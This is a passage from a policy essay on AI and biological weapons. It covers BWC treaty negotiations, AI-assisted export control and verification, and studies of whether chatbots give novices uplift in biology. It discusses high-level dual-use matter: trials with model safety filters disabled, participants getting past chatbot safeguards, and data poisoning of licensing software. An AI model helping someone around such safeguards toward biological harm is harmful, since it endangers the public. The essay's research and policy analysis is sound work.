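SIPRI took up the subject early with *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), which examined the combination of biology with 3D printing, AI and robotics. It concluded that this combination made biological weapons easier to develop and use, and that existing controls needed to adapt. It made recommendations to governments and international organisations, and also to universities, companies and amateur biologists, since a treaty between states does not directly bind the people who do the research.

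By 2026, SIPRI was asking how AI could help the people who enforce the controls. Kolja Brockmann worked on both reports. The later one starts with tasks that officials and companies already do, such as deciding whether a product needs an export licence.

Deciding whether a product needs a licence is difficult because the rules contain exceptions within exceptions. For example, a country might require a licence for very cold freezers but exempt those made for food, unless the buyer is on a watch list. A chatbot might see the word "freezer" and wrongly conclude that an ice-cream company needs a licence, or apply the food exception and miss the watch list. SIPRI's Smith and colleagues report that publicly available chatbots often make this sort of mistake when given a product description and the law.

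Some companies and research institutes therefore use AI more modestly, to ask a researcher a series of questions and send difficult cases to a specialist. Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that explains its export law, with a warning that the answers may be wrong. Governments could also use AI to find applications that qualify for a simpler type of licence, which would leave officials more time for suspicious applications. Governments would have to protect the software, since someone might feed it false data to get approval for an application that should be refused.

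AI could compare a laboratory's stock records, door logs and equipment data, and flag unusual activity that an inspector might want to ask about, such as a freezer being opened every night when staff normally open it twice a week. Similar software already monitors drug factories, but there is little public evidence of how widely high-security laboratories use it.

Smith and colleagues found no case of a government using AI to prepare its yearly BWC form, but thought AI could find old records, draft answers and catch contradictions between one year's form and the next. That would help a ministry where one official does the reporting and then changes jobs. It would probably do less for the 35 countries that have never reported, because a ministry with no one to fill in the form may also have no one to run the software. Smith and colleagues recommend treating digital skills as part of the help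 that richer members owe poorer ones under Article X.

### VERTIC and the reach of national law

Article IV of the treaty leaves enforcement to national law, and VERTIC helps countries write that law. Many of these laws follow the treaty's wording closely, which makes them hard to apply to AI. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, for example, bans agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

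Suppose a student in Leeds collects published data on a plant disease and trains a model that predicts how to make the disease spread faster.

- **She keeps the model on her computer.** The model and the dataset are information. Neither is an agent, a toxin or equipment for delivering one, so the main ban probably doesn't reach them.
- **She gives it to a man she knows is making a weapon.** Prosecutors could charge her with helping him. Her knowledge of his plan is what makes this a crime, however good or bad the model is.
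- **She emails it to a colleague abroad.** Export controls can cover software and technical information as well as goods, so she may need a licence if the model fits an entry on the control list.
- **She posts it online for anyone to download.** The law is weakest here. She isn't helping anyone in particular, and export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

The ban would apply in full if somebody used the model to make the disease agent for a hostile purpose, but by then it would be too late to stop the model from spreading.

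A government could fill this gap by requiring a licence for certain models or datasets. It would have to define them narrowly enough to exempt a plant breeder who wants to predict the same disease to stop it. Under the 1974 Act, intent separates the breeder from the attacker, but a licensing officer can't determine intent by looking at a model. A rule based on capability, like the Global Risk Index, would be easier to apply but would restrict more innocent people.

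The effects of VERTIC's legal work should be easier to trace than those of a briefing, because it is possible to check whether a country has passed a law. There is little public evidence yet that AI has changed VERTIC's legal advice.

### The proposed scientific advisory body

BWC members could copy the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board, whose 25 experts serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. A board that size can write a detailed report, but more than 160 BWC members would have no expert on it. The members could instead create a body open to all of them, which would be fairer but might turn into another negotiation.

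Under the draft being discussed, all members could take part in a Review Group, a much smaller Reporting Committee would do detailed work, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects.

AISI found that AI agents can rebuild some biological tools from published papers. Under the draft, a temporary group of specialists might examine a finding like this, and the committee might turn their work into a report. Members would discuss the subject in the Review Group, which would report to all the treaty's members every year. The Review Conference would receive a collection of five years' work. The body could only advise, so nobody would have to act on any of it.

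The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, wants the experts to be able to raise subjects themselves. Its paper *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) also recommends flexibility in what members can ask the body. Both would be important for AI, since diplomats may not know what to ask about until a model is already in use.

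Members settled the reporting schedule and the temporary groups in August 2026. They still disagreed about how to choose the experts and what should happen to any who hide a conflict of interest. Only the United States did not accept wording on fair geographical representation. Conflicts of interest could be a problem with AI because many of the people who understand the best models work for the companies that sell them.

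### Why the members have not agreed

The members set up a Working Group in December 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It deals with seven subjects, including verification, national laws and scientific developments. It also has to propose two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, mainly help for developing countries. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

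The working group's fifth session, in December 2024, went badly, and an American think tank titled its account *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group*. Meyer produced a full draft the following year. In February 2026, delegates spent most of a day on the scientific body and provisionally adopted four linked paragraphs, but they were still unsure how to create the temporary groups when the session ended (CBW Events (2026)).

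Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades, describes the August session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Meyer opened it by citing new viruses that scientists had designed with AI as evidence that the group needed to hurry. Delegates then refused to confirm some paragraphs they had already accepted in private. Meyer told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," and adjourned early.

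By the end of the week they had accepted 93.5% of the text, at least informally. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, since the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the remaining 6.5% includes some of the oldest quarrels:

- **Trade.** Some importing countries want to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment. Exporting countries want to keep the final say, because the same equipment might help to make a weapon.
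- **Consensus.** Members disagree about whether the new bodies should also need everyone's consent to act.
- **Control.** Some want the treaty's annual meeting to direct part of the work, and others would leave that to different bodies.
- **Money.** The cooperation fund would rely on voluntary gifts. The United States objected to wording that would let donors other than member states contribute. The Netherlands said it probably wouldn't give anything itself if the EU couldn't.

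The scientific body is stuck because members are negotiating it together with the cooperation body, not because they disagree about AI or about whether scientific advice would be useful. They have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts match. Developing countries have a good reason to insist on this, since they might otherwise get new scrutiny without new help, but it means that a dispute over export licences can delay a report on chatbots.

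Guthrie reports that most delegations supported the direction of the draft, but that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. The UK Government says that in the year to July 2026 it presented findings to the treaty's members that Russia had repeatedly broken the treaty. Britain also helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. This helped because some delegations had only one person available while five groups were meeting in parallel.

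### The INHR recommendations

Researchers from some of the same rival countries have agreed on more than their diplomats have. In December 2025 INHR, an organisation based in Geneva and the United States, published 20 proposals as *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The proposals came from a dialogue on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts, which set up a biology group in May 2024. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including INHR itself, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and IBBIS.

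The proposals cover both general-purpose models and AI-enabled biological tools, so they reach further than the EU's Code of Practice. Governments would:

- require regular safety tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities
- test models together with the robots and software that people connect to them
- avoid confirming a danger in the laboratory if that would mean making something dangerous
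- consider limits on the open release of some models trained on sensitive biological data
- screen orders for synthetic DNA
- name an official contact for other governments on AI and biology

Recommendation 17, on the BWC, is that governments consider creating a source of expert advice on AI and other new technologies. Governments had already been negotiating over one for three years, so the idea did not originate with INHR, but INHR got Russian and Chinese institutions to support it publicly alongside American ones.

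Agreement was easier because much of the wording is noncommittal. A government can "consider" or "explore" a measure indefinitely, and the endorsers are research bodies and companies that can't commit their countries. In August the American delegation even tried to remove the BWC draft's reference to the Tianjin guidelines on scientists' conduct, which INHR had recommended as a useful example. CLTR, CSER, UNIDIR, SIPRI and VERTIC are not among the endorsers. As a UN body, UNIDIR may not have been allowed to endorse.

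### Could AI check that countries comply?

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was surprising because the United States had opposed a verification system for more than two decades. He spoke about the proposal for less than two minutes, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

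AI could help with part of the work by comparing a country's yearly forms with its scientific papers, satellite pictures and other public information, and finding contradictions that a person might miss. For example, if a country declared one high-security laboratory but its scientists published from two, that would be a reason to ask it for an explanation.

Researchers in Hamburg are exploring whether AI could also help to monitor factories that use bacteria. According to UNIDIR, their software learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and reports when it changes, which could mean that someone has swapped the strain for a harmful one. The method is meant to protect the factory's trade secrets, a concern for companies facing inspection. It is at an early stage and would require access to the factory.

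Establishing guilt is much harder for AI. Peaceful and hostile research can look identical, and the public data are patchy. Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms, because violations are rare. If five of 10,000 relevant laboratories worldwide were secretly working on weapons, a system that detected four of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent ones would produce about 104 alarms, of which 100 would be false. Investigators could still use that list if they had the right to visit the laboratories on it, but BWC members have never agreed to such a right.

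VERTIC and King's College London have studied what signs a biological weapons programme would leave, a question that comes before designing any software to detect them. Using a method from nuclear inspections, they mapped hypothetical routes to a biological weapon, listed the signs at each stage, and asked which checks would pick them up. The treaty's existing yearly forms left important gaps, and an AI system that reads only those forms would have the same gaps.

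European researchers mostly responded cautiously to Trump. Within two weeks, James Revill of UNIDIR published an article on how AI could and could not improve verification. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London was fairly hopeful in her *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), calling the renewed interest a chance to modernise the treaty, provided the result strengthened confidence and cooperation. Smith and colleagues at SIPRI thought AI could assist human analysts but not judge compliance by itself. They pointed out that the BWC has no body to receive an AI system's findings and no procedure for an accused country to dispute them.

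The harshest reply was *A very thin gruel indeed*, published on The Trench, the website of the Belgian disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. He was sceptical of the whole idea and complained that the speech had little substance.

Some Americans were more positive, and NTI welcomed the president's interest in the subject. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment advised BWC members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. The advice was sensible in December 2025, when it was unclear what the US government would do next. But in August 2026 American delegates were questioning the words "legally-binding" in the draft's section on verification, which suggests the opening was smaller than he had hoped.

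Trump promised a system that everyone could trust, and that trust may be harder to achieve than the technology. Russia and China would have to trust a system that an American company had probably built, using data someone had chosen. If the system flagged a suspected Russian violation, Russia would say the software was biased, and without inspectors no one could settle the dispute.

### What is due at the 2027 Review Conference

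The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. At the treaty's annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, member states must choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The Working Group must report to that conference.

If the group agrees on its report, the conference should be able to set up the scientific and cooperation bodies. It would also consider another working group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. Meyer wants the conference to put as much as possible into effect immediately, because members might otherwise have to wait for the next conference in 2032. Even if it does, the first advice on AI would take time, because members would have to choose the experts.

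Guthrie finds it hard to see what the conference could achieve if the group fails, since many governments would be reluctant to spend another four years on talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". A few delegates have privately begun to talk about working through another agreement, perhaps the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice could support investigations of suspected attacks under that protocol. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so members wouldn't have to negotiate a cooperation body at the same time, but developing countries would lose the part of the deal they care about most.

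## Checking the claims: sceptical security scholars

AI testers in London, rule-makers in Brussels and many diplomats in Geneva think AI could make a biological attack more likely. Some scholars who study past weapons programmes find the case much weaker than officials assume. The best-known British ones worked at King's College London and criticised similar claims about an earlier technology eight years before ChatGPT was released.

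The claim rests on four premises:

1. Attackers fail mainly because they lack knowledge.
2. AI can supply that knowledge.
3. If a model scores well on biology tests, people who use it will do better in a laboratory.
4. People who want to carry out an attack would use AI to do it.

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are only partly true. For instance, AI could still raise the risk a little if knowledge is only one obstacle among several. But the argument fails if any premise is plainly false.

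### What stops attackers

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, examined fears about synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. They described five "myths" that they kept meeting in policy discussions:

- Synthetic biology reduces the need for skill, which helps terrorists.
- Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with know-how and equipment.
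- Cheap mail-order DNA makes it easier to create dangerous germs.
- Scientists could design radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

They objected that officials built policy on misleading assumptions, especially by overlooking tacit knowledge. They did not mean that the myths were simply false, or that there was no threat. Replacing "synthetic biology" with "AI" in the first myth gives something close to the first two premises.

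Some of their evidence came from watching people try to do biology. Student teams in the iGEM competition had to repeat many failed experiments, even with help from senior academics. Amateurs in Manchester found using a pipette the hardest part of one project, and the more experienced among them said it had taken weeks to learn. Aum Shinrikyo had a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library, but its repeated biological attacks caused no disease.

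Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American scholar of weapons programmes, has made the fullest version of this argument about AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received samples of an anthrax weapon and extensive instructions for producing it. The factory took five years to succeed and needed the weapon's designers to come and work beside its staff. Because trained people with official support could not succeed from instructions alone, she sees little reason to think a beginner could succeed with a chatbot's. However, the Soviet example involves industrial production, so it may exaggerate the difficulty for a group with smaller aims.

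The most direct reply is a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb and on past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses.

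The Norwegian case is good evidence against the idea that difficult practical work always needs a team or a teacher. But chemicals behave more predictably than living cells. The bomber also managed without a chatbot, so his success shows that a determined person can overcome this sort of obstacle, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help.

Both sides can cite the Aum Shinrikyo cult as evidence. Sandbrink thought a chatbot might have corrected its chief scientist's basic misunderstandings, while Jefferson and her colleagues saw a group that had the equipment but not the skill to use it. The cult may well have lacked both knowledge and skill. Missing knowledge is therefore a real obstacle, but there is little historical evidence that it is the main one.

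### What a chatbot can teach

*Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The examples in the table come from an imaginary restaurant.

| Kind | Example | Could a chatbot pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: people could write it down but haven't | The oven runs hot, so cakes need less time | Often, if the cook describes the burnt cakes |
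| Somatic: the body learns it through practice | Filleting a fish neatly | Partly, but the cook still has to practise |
| Communal: a team develops it by working together | Knowing when each person should start a dish on a busy night | Hardly, for someone working alone |

The sceptics' case is weakest for the first kind. Revill and Jefferson themselves did not regard tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier, because they thought information technology had already eroded some aspects of it.

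Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge's CSER doubts that a chatbot's instructions would be enough to produce a usable weapon, even if someone had removed the chatbot's safeguards. In *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, she points out that designs need repeated real-world testing and regards the move from computer to laboratory as a major obstacle. But she asks what will happen as AI gets better at training people interactively and laboratories become more automated.

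Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. An expert can spot the error but still has to test the corrected version in the laboratory. She also objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down, because this leaves out what teams know and what people do without noticing.

The best reply to the sceptics is that chatbots can now handle images as well as text, as AISI's tests with photographs of experiments showed. Advice on a photographed result should help with weak tacit knowledge and perhaps speed up practice, but a beginner working alone would still lack a team.

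Developers' claims are poor evidence on this premise, and independent experiments are more useful. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how leading synthetic biologists promoted their field by promising to reduce the need for skill, and how that promise alarmed security officials. AI companies have a similar incentive to describe their models as expert scientists, because it helps sell them.

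### From test scores to laboratory work

In December 2024 there were few such experiments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the four best-known studies of chatbots and attack planning. Its 13 authors included researchers at Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London.

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
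| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

All four measured information or plans, and none tested whether anyone could carry out the work. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in the three that had an internet comparison. Aidan Peppin and his co-authors judged that AI posed no immediate biological risk. They also asked for studies that considered every stage of an attack, with proper controls and more realistic conditions.

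Their criticism of the evidence was fair, but small studies that find no significant effect can easily miss a real one. The models tested were also much weaker than today's. Peppin and some of his co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models and could benefit from lighter rules. Another co-author, Anka Reuel, helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, though the paper says the two jobs were unrelated.

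Two studies published in February 2026 provide much better evidence. The first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is the laboratory trial that the critics had wanted. An American organisation called Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

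The five tasks were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and included measuring small amounts of liquid and keeping cells alive. The participants had a full laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

| Measure | Chatbots and internet | Internet only | Success rate with chatbots, relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
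| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The chatbot group did worse on the main measure by one person, a difference that means very little. Because so few people finished, the researchers added a pooled estimate afterwards. It put success on a typical task at 1.42 times as likely with AI, with an interval from about a quarter less likely to 2.62 times as likely. Their model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat on such a task.

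Other results also suggested that the chatbots helped. People with chatbots got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Small gains at each step could add up over a long project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. But the model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), perhaps because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task.

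In the second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems that they could do entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as an odds ratio. As with AISI's figure of 4.7, the odds ratio overstates the increase in the success rate, which was still large, at a factor of about three and a half. On one virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%.

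This study has its own weaknesses. Only 57 people took part, and 10 of them did the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Some participants already had experience of testing chatbots or writing instructions for them, which most beginners lack. The result is strong evidence that AI helps people answer hard biology questions, but the effect may be larger or smaller for the wider public.

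### Why both studies can be right

A chatbot can teach theory well but is much less useful for learning a physical skill. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested theoretical knowledge, while the laboratory trial tested practical skill. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show what a movement looks like.

One exception in the computer study supports this explanation. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%, which Zhang and colleagues considered similar. AI may have lost its advantage because the novices no longer needed help finding the information. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

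The laboratory results don't fit the sceptics' theory perfectly, though. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was therefore less of a barrier than expected on that task. On another task, joining pieces of DNA, AI failed to provide reliable explicit knowledge, as the chatbots often gave people the wrong sequences and materials.

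Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. This is a good reason to be careful with expert forecasts of biological risk, including those that governments use because they have nothing better.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

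### Mid-2025 results and later models

The trial's participants mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available towards the end. By autumn 2026 AISI was testing models several generations newer. Better models may stop making mistakes such as giving wrong DNA sequences, so a repeat of the trial could produce a larger effect. Newer models can't make cells grow faster or improve anyone's manual skill, although laboratory automation might eventually make manual skill less important.

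People may also learn to use AI better. In the computer study, chatbots working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph.

AISI reported that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed in the laboratory, but this trial found no clear relationship between chatbot use and success at growing cells. Over time, participants with chatbots became less convinced that AI was helping, while those without them became more convinced that it would have helped.

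Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The models had their safety filters switched off, and the organisers provided the laboratory and materials. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It is better used as a baseline for repeating the same tasks with new models, which would show whether the effect is growing. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial using 2026 models.

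Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of CLTR discussed the view that people with some relevant ability get a more dangerous boost than amateurs, because they can recognise bad advice and already know how to use the equipment. A trial with such people would be a much tougher test of premise three, but it would also be harder to run safely.

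### Who would use it

Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. A cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984, Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed in the 1990s, and someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. Jefferson and colleagues thought these attackers wanted to cause panic and disruption more than to kill huge numbers of people. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about AI, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) similarly noted that biological attacks have been extremely rare and that those by groups outside government have been basic.

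The obvious reply is Dario Amodei's argument that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. Klempner (2026) also argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*.

A calculation shows why this matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one in a million people would attack if able to. Among 30,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there would probably be none. If AI made 30 million people capable, there would be about 30.

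The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nothing in the laboratory trial suggests that AI can make 30 million people capable. Still, the example shows why a history of few attacks is only limited reassurance if many more people become capable. It also shows why premise four depends on the other three, since extremists can't use a capability that AI doesn't give them.

Sundaram suggests that AI could also change motives by spreading the idea that biological weapons are useful or necessary, weakening the taboo against them. This is a possible danger even if chatbots are bad at teaching laboratory skills, though there is little evidence of it so far.

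### Doubts about risk, priority and remedies

Critics of the AI claim often appear together in debates, but they disagree with different parts of government policy.

| What they doubt | Example | What they want instead |
|---|---|---|
| That current AI adds much risk | *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | Better experiments that consider the whole path to an attack |
| That AI deserves so much attention | Lentzos and colleagues | A structured assessment of AI alongside other threats |
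| That regulating AI should come first | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Export controls, treaty inspections and studies of working scientists |

Doubts about the risk are the easiest claims to test. A larger trial with current models could show a big effect, which would be a good reason to revise the conclusion of a 2024 review. The review itself says that dismissing the danger altogether would be irresponsible. Kathleen Vogel, an American scholar of biological weapons, took a similar position after Donald Trump proposed an AI verification system in 2025. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, she wrote that AI could become a concern for weapons development but that the possibility "remains distant".

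New trial results wouldn't settle how much priority AI should get. Lentzos and colleagues worry that attention to AI will distract people from other biological threats and from the reasons governments or terrorists choose particular weapons. Critics of the Bletchley summit similarly complained that it neglected AI's present harms. The objection is strongest against money spent only on testing chatbots, and weaker against DNA screening or disease surveillance, which have other uses.

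Ben Ouagrham-Gormley focuses mainly on remedies. She thinks governments should disrupt a weapons programme's attempts to gain expertise and to bring its different parts together. Export controls can force a secret programme to buy mismatched equipment, which causes delays and new technical problems. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme move its equipment or destroy its stocks. She accepts that AI could be dangerous but wants any regulation to be based on close study of what scientists can actually do with it.

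Her argument is more persuasive against restrictions on biological research than against a duty to test models. The EU's Code of Practice mostly commits companies to collecting the kind of evidence she wants, although it also requires safeguards. Waiting for evidence is riskier with open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. But export controls and inspections would still be useful even if a company's safeguards failed.

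Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. They want developers either to show that their models don't make dangerous biology much easier or to add much stronger safeguards before release. As evidence, they report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the existing safeguards. That figure includes anyone who didn't mention a problem, so it doesn't establish that nine out of ten people could get help with a weapon.

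Few of the sceptics have clearly changed their minds. Filippa Lentzos helped write the 2014 paper on myths, then in 2022 co-wrote the warning about drug-discovery software that came out of the Spiez conference. Two years later she and her colleagues called the anticipated risk from AI "hypothetical". These positions are compatible, because software can suggest a dangerous molecule to a specialist without making it easy for a beginner to build a weapon.

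RAND's publications show a sharper change. Its 2024 experiment found no significant uplift, while the title of Brent and McKelvey's December 2025 paper states that current AI models increase the risk. But different people wrote the two publications, and the models had improved in between.
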